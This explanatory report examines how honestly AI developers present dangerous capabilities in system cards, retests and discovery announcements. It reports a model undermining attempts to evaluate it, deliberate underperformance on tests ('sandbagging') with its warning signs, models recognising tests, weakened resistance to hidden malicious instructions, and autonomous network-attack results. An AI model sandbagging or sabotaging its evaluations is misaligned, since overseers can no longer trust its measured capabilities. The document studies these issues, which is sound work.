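*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a more recent analysis from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the card Anthropic published in June 2026 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers judged the documents and did not test the models.

The researchers' clearest example of slanted presentation concerns a model's behaviour rather than its abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test and evaluate it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all this in the system card, but under a headline the researchers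 call reassuring. The researchers found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic therefore disclosed the bad news but played it down, which fits the incentive to reassure. This is a fault of framing and does not show that Anthropic understated any dangerous ability. The researchers' other main complaint was that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because Anthropic had used internal software and settings unavailable to the public. If those scores are wrong, the commercial incentive would make them too high.

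Simula also reports that Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Independent testers may therefore get low scores because of the safeguard and wrongly conclude that the underlying model is weak.

Anthropic did better than its competitors on comparisons with rival models and on disclosure of test questions that had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped publishing some details about such leaks. The researchers treat most of the problems they found as common to the industry. This makes one company's dishonesty a less likely explanation, and it is what one would expect if all the companies face the same incentives.

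### When other testers get different results

Disclosure can be poor while the scores are right, so the more direct check is to run a test again. In several known cases, a dangerous or sensitive ability turned out to be stronger than the first result suggested:

| Test | First result | Other result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (Claude Sonnet 3.6) | 0.21, from Anthropic | 0.51, from METR | Probably prompts and software |
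| An AI research test (Gemini) | About 0.15, from Google DeepMind | About 0.72, also from Google DeepMind | Several attempts instead of one |
| One set of hacking tests | 5%, from Meta | 100%, from outside researchers | Better elicitation |

Anthropic reported a RE-Bench score of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, only 0.03 above its score for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already published a score for Sonnet 3.6 that was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's for the same model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable.

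In the second case, Google DeepMind corrected its own figure upwards. If the score were a simple pass rate, eight independent attempts would be enough to raise it from 15% to 73%. In the third case, Meta had concluded that the model was not dangerous at hacking. Meta's evidence did not support that conclusion, but it was apparently correct. The model's score later rose to 100%, but the tests were too easy for that to show it was dangerous.

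The results in all these cases match developers' incentives. Epoch AI got a lower score than OpenAI had advertised when it retested o3 on mathematics, an ability that helps sell models, while outsiders who retested abilities that worry regulators got higher scores than developers had reported. But critics picked the cases in the table because they were bad, so the cases cannot show how often developers understate an ability or by how much.

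Outsiders have also found less ability than a developer's publicity might suggest. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used the title of *Kimi K3* to present the model as "Open Frontier Intelligence". The British and American governments' AI testing centres then tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, it reached step 17, while the American models best at hacking reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3 did not refuse the task, so its safeguards cannot explain the lower result.

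This result comes from a narrow test, whereas Moonshot's advertising had praised K3's general ability. A model can be close to the best at office work and well behind at breaking into networks. The test shows why readers can't safely infer a dangerous ability from a commercial one, but it does not show that Moonshot misreported a hacking score.

An outside retest is not necessarily more accurate than the developer's own test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside testers often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time. They may therefore find less than the developer did and make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

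### Motive, weak testing, secrecy and test recognition

A model can score low on a dangerous-capability test because the developer wanted a low score or because the testers used a poor set-up. Poor set-ups should lower a model's scores on every kind of test, including those where the developer would like a high score. Motivated understatement should show up as unequal effort. If a company gave a model 64 attempts and plenty of computation on a mathematics test in its launch post, but one attempt and basic software on a hacking test in its system card, rushed or careless testing would be a poor explanation for the difference.

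The limited evidence available suggests that it would be worth comparing the effort labs put into headline results with the effort they put into tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used "aggressive" computation for its headline mathematics result with o3, while both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed one attempt on tests of AI research in their 2025 reports. These were different tests, though, and some difference in effort is reasonable, since customers may run a model only once on each task while a determined attacker can try many times.

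Secrecy about hazards leads developers to omit details more than to report low scores. Publishing the exact prompts for a weapons test might help somebody build a weapon, and publishing the questions lets them leak into training data. The STREAM comparison accepted such reasons if an independent party had seen the details and vouched for them. It also pointed out that elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer is withholding its methods to prevent harm or to protect its business.

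A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms on a test to avoid restrictions, which *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) calls "capability sandbagging". The paper's proposed warning signs include correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, uneven results on equally hard tasks, and lower scores on benchmarks than in real work. The last sign is weak because a poor test set-up has the same effect.

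The concern has become more pressing as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and that its scores on some biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that the model might be sandbagging but did not claim to have found it doing so. The slight fall could equally be due to chance or a side effect of training. If the model was sandbagging, OpenAI would have unintentionally understated its ability.

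When a model can tell that it is being tested, its developer can also be left with little but opinion to go on. For one of Anthropic's earlier cards, the evaluation group Apollo Research could not produce a meaningful result because the model too often recognized that it was in a test. Anthropic judged whether the same model could work autonomously mainly from an internal survey of 16 people. Anthropic was open about this and expected the problem to get worse. All 16 worked for the company that wanted to release the model, though they may have answered honestly.

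### Developers that declared a danger

A strong version of the incentive explanation would predict that developers never admit to crossing a threshold. They have done so repeatedly.

In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it might have dangerous biological abilities, without proving that the model needed them. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a model it had not yet released, a day after reaching that conclusion. It noted that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High.

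In September, OpenAI went further and declared in *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI put the Critical rating near the top of Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026). By contrast, Simula's researchers had found that Anthropic put bad news where readers of its card could easily miss it.

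According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating led OpenAI to isolate the model more strictly, encrypt saved copies of it and monitor its use of tools. But OpenAI still released Astra, and on the same page called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A company has much less to lose by admitting to a dangerous ability when the admission leads to extra security than when it leads to a ban.

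In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for hacking and High for biology, but rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of system cards, gave OpenAI credit for admitting this "rather than dodging".

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the models were better at hacking than any others it had released. It also acknowledged greater uncertainty after incidents in its hacking tests.

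AI developers may find it easier to admit dangerous hacking capabilities than dangerous biological ones. Defenders and attackers both need to find software flaws, so companies will pay for a model that can do it, and outsiders can test a released model's hacking skills. There is no comparable market for a model that helps novices make pathogens. If incentives matter, developers should understate hacking capabilities less than biological ones in their system cards. OpenAI's ratings fit that prediction but do not confirm it, because its models may be better at hacking than at biology.

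### Moonshot's smaller hacking score

In October 2026 Moonshot took the unusual step of advertising that it had made a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at exploiting software flaws. It announced the model as open-weight. During training, Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to exploit these flaws was rising steadily. It traced the rise to security material in two stages of the training, removed that material from both, and kept the general coding tasks.

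Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, using the source code and a short hint. The version without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% and that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, had scored 85.7%.

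Moonshot could therefore have described the same result as a rise in hacking ability from 33.3% to 81.0%. The removals cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement the new training would otherwise have brought. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomed the comparison as rare but judged the cut more modest than Moonshot's framing suggested.

The scoring rule also matters, because Moonshot allowed three attempts at each task. If the attempts were independent, a score of 81% implies that the released model succeeded on at least 43% of single attempts. A developer trying to make the model look harmless could have published the lower single-attempt rate. Moonshot used the more generous rule and also published the 90.5%, so this is a poor example of understatement.

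Moonshot had several reasons to want a lower number for its new Kimi model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that China had proposed export controls the week before that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot itself said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The timing doesn't show which of these motives mattered, though Moonshot must have begun filtering the data well before the proposal came out.

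Elsewhere in the same announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Moonshot presented this high coding score as good news, as it did the model's lower score on hacking. This reflects the two incentives described at the start of this section, but Moonshot responded to the incentive to report low hacking ability by changing the model as well as the wording.

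### Do higher stakes make system cards less honest?

Some observers expect system cards to become less reliable as AI becomes more dangerous. A developer can truthfully call a harmless model safe, but as the real risk rises, the same claim departs further from the evidence. Governments also become more willing to take drastic action, so a company that reports honestly could lose its lead over competitors. Developers would then have more reason to mislead the authorities, the public and even their own staff. More of the evidence would also be secret by then, so outsiders would be less able to catch them.

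Some factors work against understatement. Companies may put more work into more important system cards, which governments and rivals also have more reason to read closely. AI systems could repeat experiments and read far more test records than people can.

The cases from 2026 do not fit the simplest version of the argument. Risks were higher than in 2025, yet in September OpenAI declared that a Critical threshold had been reached, months after the US government had forced a rival's models off the market. In the spring of 2025, when OpenAI's models were much weaker, it described them as on the cusp of a lower threshold but did not explain why they had not crossed it.

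The evidence doesn't rule out a more careful version of the claim, which predicts that developers will be least honest when an admission would stop them from releasing a model. None of these admissions stopped a release. OpenAI's policy let it release a Critical model with enough protection, and Moonshot's principle allowed it to publish a model that solved 81% of the exploit tasks. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card also suggests that pressure may change what a card emphasizes before it changes the facts reported.

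The declared cases are a biased sample. It becomes widely known when a developer admits that a model has crossed a threshold, but a wrong conclusion that a model has not crossed one may go unnoticed until someone outside the company tests the model properly or misuses it. Outsiders may never test models that a company uses only internally.

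## Is warning that a model is dangerous a form of promotion?

OpenAI's safety page for GPT-6 Astra described the model as both dangerous and highly capable. Some critics of the industry think both claims serve to advertise the model. A model that can break into a well-defended network can presumably handle a company's paperwork, so calling it dangerous also implies that it is capable. These critics argue that developers overstate the danger because they benefit from warning about it.

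In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the charge that AI companies warn of danger to serve their own interests, and describes several versions of it. One is that warnings make the product look clever to buyers. Another is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is that companies want rules that would leave AI to a few large firms. The same suspicion surrounds their recent proposals to slow development.

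People who call these warnings promotion often don't say whether they think executives are lying or merely profiting. The difference matters because a warning can be sincere and accurate and still bring in money. Only evidence about the model can show whether a warning overstates the model's capabilities.

### From GPT-2 to "criti-hype"

The pattern goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

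OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, so its warning about GPT-2 is a weak example of product advertising. But it did need money. It set up a for-profit arm the month after announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. GPT-2's longer texts tended to wander and contradict themselves, and its release did no obvious harm. OpenAI's concern seems more justified as a forecast, since later models can produce convincing text in any quantity.

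Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay to describe criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly writing about academics and journalists who believe a company's boasts about its technology and then present them as a threat. In *A Guide For Tech Journalism*, Weiss-Blatt similarly advised reporters to be wary of both boastful technologists and overconfident critics. Vice later interviewed Vinsel for a podcast that applied the idea to fears about AI. By 2026 writers were using the term for the companies' own warnings, which is a different accusation because the companies have a product to sell.

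### The charge in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned of a high chance that AI would escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the probability of extinction within a decade above 10%.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, treats these statements as criti-hype, because a technology that could destroy humanity must also seem to deserve enormous investment. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks they are wrong about the danger. His argument depends on what "goal" means. Engineers train a language model to reduce the gap between its predictions and the right answers, and researchers may call that its goal. Seymour thinks the word only describes a regular pattern in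 the model's behavior. Warnings about extinction depend on treating the goal as a real cause that could lead the model to acquire further goals, such as protecting itself or gathering resources.

This objection has the same weakness as the argument about meaning that Bowman complained about, because we can't predict what a system will do from what a word means. A chess program wants nothing, but it still wins games, and an opponent can predict its moves well by treating it as if it wanted to win. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can produce a model that resists being switched off. Seymour makes a stronger point in doubting that one unintended goal would necessarily lead to all the others.

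Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Jones complains that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence and that reporters repeated their round numbers without asking for evidence. He compares the warnings with failed predictions such as Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would disappear within two years. But Gates was promising success, and the comparison shows only that technology leaders make poor forecasts. That is a reason to doubt their warnings, but it doesn't show that they issue warnings to sell things. Jones also accepts that AI could pose serious risks by helping to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and he worries that exaggeration will make people ignore those risks.

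Jacobin published a reply to the criti-hype argument the day after Seymour's article. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips argues that the left should confront the dangers of AI through unions and regulation instead of dismissing them as hype.

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, distinguishes more clearly than the others between whether people in the laboratories believe their warnings and whether the warnings benefit the industry. He accepts that these people are convinced they may end humanity. He gives their conviction little weight as evidence, because many of them belong to one community whose members have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. He also thinks their warnings produce another round of marketing, whatever they intended.

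Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have helped spread the idea that safety warnings are a corporate plot. Anyone who dismisses a warning because of the speaker's motives would have to be equally suspicious of this idea.

### Does Alexander's reply work?

The first of Alexander's three objections is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning,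 who began warning the public in 2023.

This is good evidence that company marketing departments did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence that people outside the companies are "just as worried", since Alexander doesn't compare their answers with those of company employees. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Alexander describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit to speak out. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which could give him a financial motive to reassure people, but he was dismissing such fears long before he founded it.

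Alexander's next objection is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race in which safety would suffer. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that laboratories form a coalition to prevent such a race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the plan would help the company raise money and win.

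The record makes it very unlikely that Amodei made up his fears to promote Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021. It cannot show that a particular warning is accurate, or that nobody considered its commercial value before publishing it. Alexander himself notes that company warnings have recently become much more dire, and a belief that dates from 2013 doesn't explain the change. More capable models could explain it, as could Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public.

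Seymour also points out that OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared what a competitor might build. If the technology is coming anyway, the argument goes, conscientious people had better build it first. For anyone who accepts this, the fear is the reason to start a company, so it makes little sense to ask whether belief or business came first.

Finally, Alexander says that if these plots existed, they would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells governments its product might kill everyone invites them to ban it. The US directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 shows how expensive government alarm can be, even if Anthropic's warnings did not cause the directive. But a bad long-term plan can still help a company raise money in its next funding round. Karpf cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who has repeatedly pointed out that Sam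 Altman's talk of world-ending technology is a very good sales pitch.

The charge that warnings are a form of promotion is more plausible for some warnings than others. A bank seems unlikely to buy a product because it might cause human extinction. A warning that a model is extremely good at breaking into computers is much more useful to a salesperson, because the same skill can help the bank find its own weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is therefore a good test of the charge. Its abilities are also easier to measure than the probability of extinction.

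### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

In the system card, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable" at security tasks in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post from the company on the same day.

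Anthropic decided not to sell the model generally. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations had access in early May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join several of them together.

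A footnote in the system card adds that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, and the main text rates catastrophic risks as low. The risks assessed under that policy were chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of AI research. A serious hacking risk could fall outside all of these, so the footnote and the low rating don't establish that the restriction was for show.

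### What the British government's tests found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell. Some were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to reach hidden text. On the hardest exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

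Each of these exercises tests one skill, while a real attack may require dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a second network that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office systems before reaching that equipment.

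AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published those results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Model | Full takeovers of "The Last Ones" | Full takeovers of "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three more than a third of the time. The results on "Cooling Tower" make a real difference more likely.

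The networks were also easier targets than most real ones. Each test started with the attacker inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. On a defended network, a failed first attempt might alert the staff and ruin the other four. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

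Other features of the tests made the model look weaker. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI also measured how long a task models could complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted. But only six of the tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could not measure how far ahead of the trend it was.

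### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness and then exploit it. Finding one might mean noticing a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that crashes the program or lets the attacker run their own code. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined them separately.

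To measure how well models exploit security flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one scale, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Many people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found two reasons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 and weaker than the version that Anthropic gave its partners. Models also scored close to the maximum on several popular benchmarks, but harder ones revealed a gap. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that models could fully exploit only 60–70% of them. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect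 score, so a model that exploited 26% of the flaws would get 40%. Its results changed little if the maximum was set anywhere from 50% up.

The index is not fully independent of the developers. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests, including SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic created and ran itself. Other scores came from OpenAI's system cards. But the four sets also included AISI's own results, which also show Mythos Preview ahead.

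The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 organizations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May.

These organizations had also started searching much harder for flaws, with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Suppose an old model finds ten flaws for every $1,000 and a new one finds twelve. If spending rises tenfold when the new model arrives, the number of flaws found rises twelvefold, although the new model finds only 20% more per dollar. A proper comparison would give both models the same code and budget.

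Earlier models were already good at finding flaws in code. AISLE, a startup, reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. But recognizing a flaw can be much easier than finding it if someone has already picked out the right piece of code. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find.

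Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, without being a great advance on earlier models. Its main practical advantages seem to be fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. Both save time for the people who check its reports.

### How long was Anthropic's lead?

Anthropic also estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Within weeks, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was close. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 fully took over "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, one fewer than AISI's later figure, and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in AI. That would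 make a long lead in hacking hard to keep.

Anthropic's estimate is closer to correct for the stronger version of Mythos Preview. By Epoch AI's central figures, that version was about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5. This is less than Anthropic's minimum of six months, although the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a longer lead. The estimate made Anthropic's product look better than it was, as the promotional explanation would predict, and it also understated the danger by suggesting that defenders had more time than they did.

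The parts of the warning therefore fared differently:

| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can carry out attacks without human help | AISI: three of ten full takeovers, later six of ten | Correct for small, undefended networks |
| It is a leap in exploiting flaws | Epoch AI: about seven months ahead of trend | Correct |
| It is a leap in finding flaws | Many more recorded flaws, but also much more spending | Unproven |
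| Rivals need six to 18 months to catch up | GPT-5.5 came close within weeks | Probably too long |
| General release would help attackers | No direct test | Plausible |

A warning that leads people to take effective precautions looks exaggerated afterwards because the harm never happens. Sceptics have pointed out that no disaster followed the launch of GPT-5.5, but OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave only vetted defenders access to a less restricted one. Project Glasswing also fixed flaws that attackers might otherwise have used.

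### Telling an accurate warning from a promotional one

How much a warning should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the company would have been to give it anyway. Let d be the reader's initial estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous, a the chance that the company warns about a dangerous model, and b the chance that it warns about a harmless one. After a warning, the probability of danger is

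P = da / (da + (1 − d)b)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the company would warn about 90% of its dangerous models. If warnings are good for business and the company would also warn about 60% of its harmless models, a warning raises the chance that this model is dangerous only to 27%. If warnings are bad for business and the company would warn about just 10% of its harmless models, a warning raises that chance to 69%. Sincere belief can also weaken the evidence, as a sales motive does, because an executive who has believed for years that AI is dangerous may warn about a harmless model.

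Costs are therefore useful evidence, but people disagree about how large they are. Alexander notes that Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars, while Karpf expects him to find another well-paid job in AI safety quickly. Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview, but only for about two months, until it launched Fable 5 for the public. The $100 million in free use presumably cost Anthropic less than that to provide, and it introduced potential customers to the product. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) applies a similar test to Amodei's September call for slower development. Legum calls the proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing its own work.

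A warning is also more believable if it makes the company's product look worse. The system card for Mythos Preview describes reckless actions by early versions of the model and problems with Anthropic's own safety procedures. Neither disclosure would help much to sell the model. The most flattering part of the warning, the claim that no rival would match the model's hacking skills for at least six months, held up badly. Buyers would have had less reason to be impressed if Anthropic had announced that cheap older models could already find many of the same software flaws.

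Some statements both warn of danger and promote the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, highlighted a line in Anthropic's IPO filing that says the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. The line is a warning about risk, but also a sign to investors that the company's research may be about to speed up. A company that hides an important risk from investors can face lawsuits, so Anthropic had a reason to include the line even if it did not expect to gain from it.

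In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research as compressing two years of progress into one, and judged that the model had not reached it. That definition at least gives outsiders something to check. Amodei's September essay, according to Legum, warned that in six months to a year, models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", meaning by September 2027 at the latest. The word "could" makes the warning harder to disprove, but government testers could measure whether models are approaching that ability, as AISI did for Mythos Preview, without waiting for anyone to attempt it.

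## What do announcements of AI discoveries leave out?

In October 2025, OpenAI staff exaggerated a claim that AI had solved an open mathematical problem, although they got none of the mathematics wrong. Such claims should be hard to exaggerate, because anyone with the right training can check a proof line by line.

The problems came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks questions left behind by Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the site lists 1,179 of them, and Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University began browsing it that month. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI used GPT-5 to search for relevant papers and found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

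Finding a solution can mean working it out or coming across it in an old journal. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had earlier led the "Sparks" paper on GPT-4, had made a similar claim, and he acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature. The site's "open" label had never been a reliable sign that a solution would be new. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and that some of the solutions were already years old.

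AI has since solved far harder problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Weil's claim would hardly be news today, but the episode shows how a correct result can support a false announcement, which can still happen with much more impressive results.

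### Five claims in one

An announcement of a discovery usually combines several claims, and different evidence bears on each:

| Claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| The result is correct | A computer check of the proof, or a repeat of the experiment |
| It is new | A search of published work, and dated drafts of unpublished work |
| It matters | Specialists' opinions, preferably from before anyone had the answer |
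| The AI did it alone | The prompts, the full record of the work and the failed attempts |
| Earlier work gets its due | A reading by people who know the field |

The ten Erdős solutions were correct but not new. The fourth claim, that a system can do research without people, has the widest implications because such a system might also speed up its own development. It is also one of the hardest for outsiders to check, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

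If incentives shape these announcements, claims about whether a result is correct should be less slanted than claims about how autonomously the AI worked or who deserves credit, because an incorrect result can embarrass a company within days.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Someone also has to write the theorem in Lean, and the computer cannot check whether the Lean version matches the theorem in the announcement.

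Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation

a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>

which has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A natural-looking Lean version asserts that no "natural numbers" satisfy it. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake in the other direction would be harder to notice. If the Lean version covers fewer cases than the real theorem, a proof of it can pass the computer's check and still fall short of what the developer announced.

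On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, but a reader could easily assume that it covers each main theorem.

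Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Around 5,600 lines of code define what the theorem is about, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

Announcements of AI discoveries can leave out how often the model failed. When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026 and put the cost at less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noticed that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If each attempt costs c and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average cost per success, including failed attempts, is c/p.

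OpenAI was more open about failures in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so 372 results is a success rate of about 9%. If each attempt cost $2,000, each solved problem would cost about $21,500 at that rate, or about $4,400 at the 45% rate that the paper cites from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Either is cheap for a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. The unreported failures matter more to someone who wants to know whether the model will solve the next problem.

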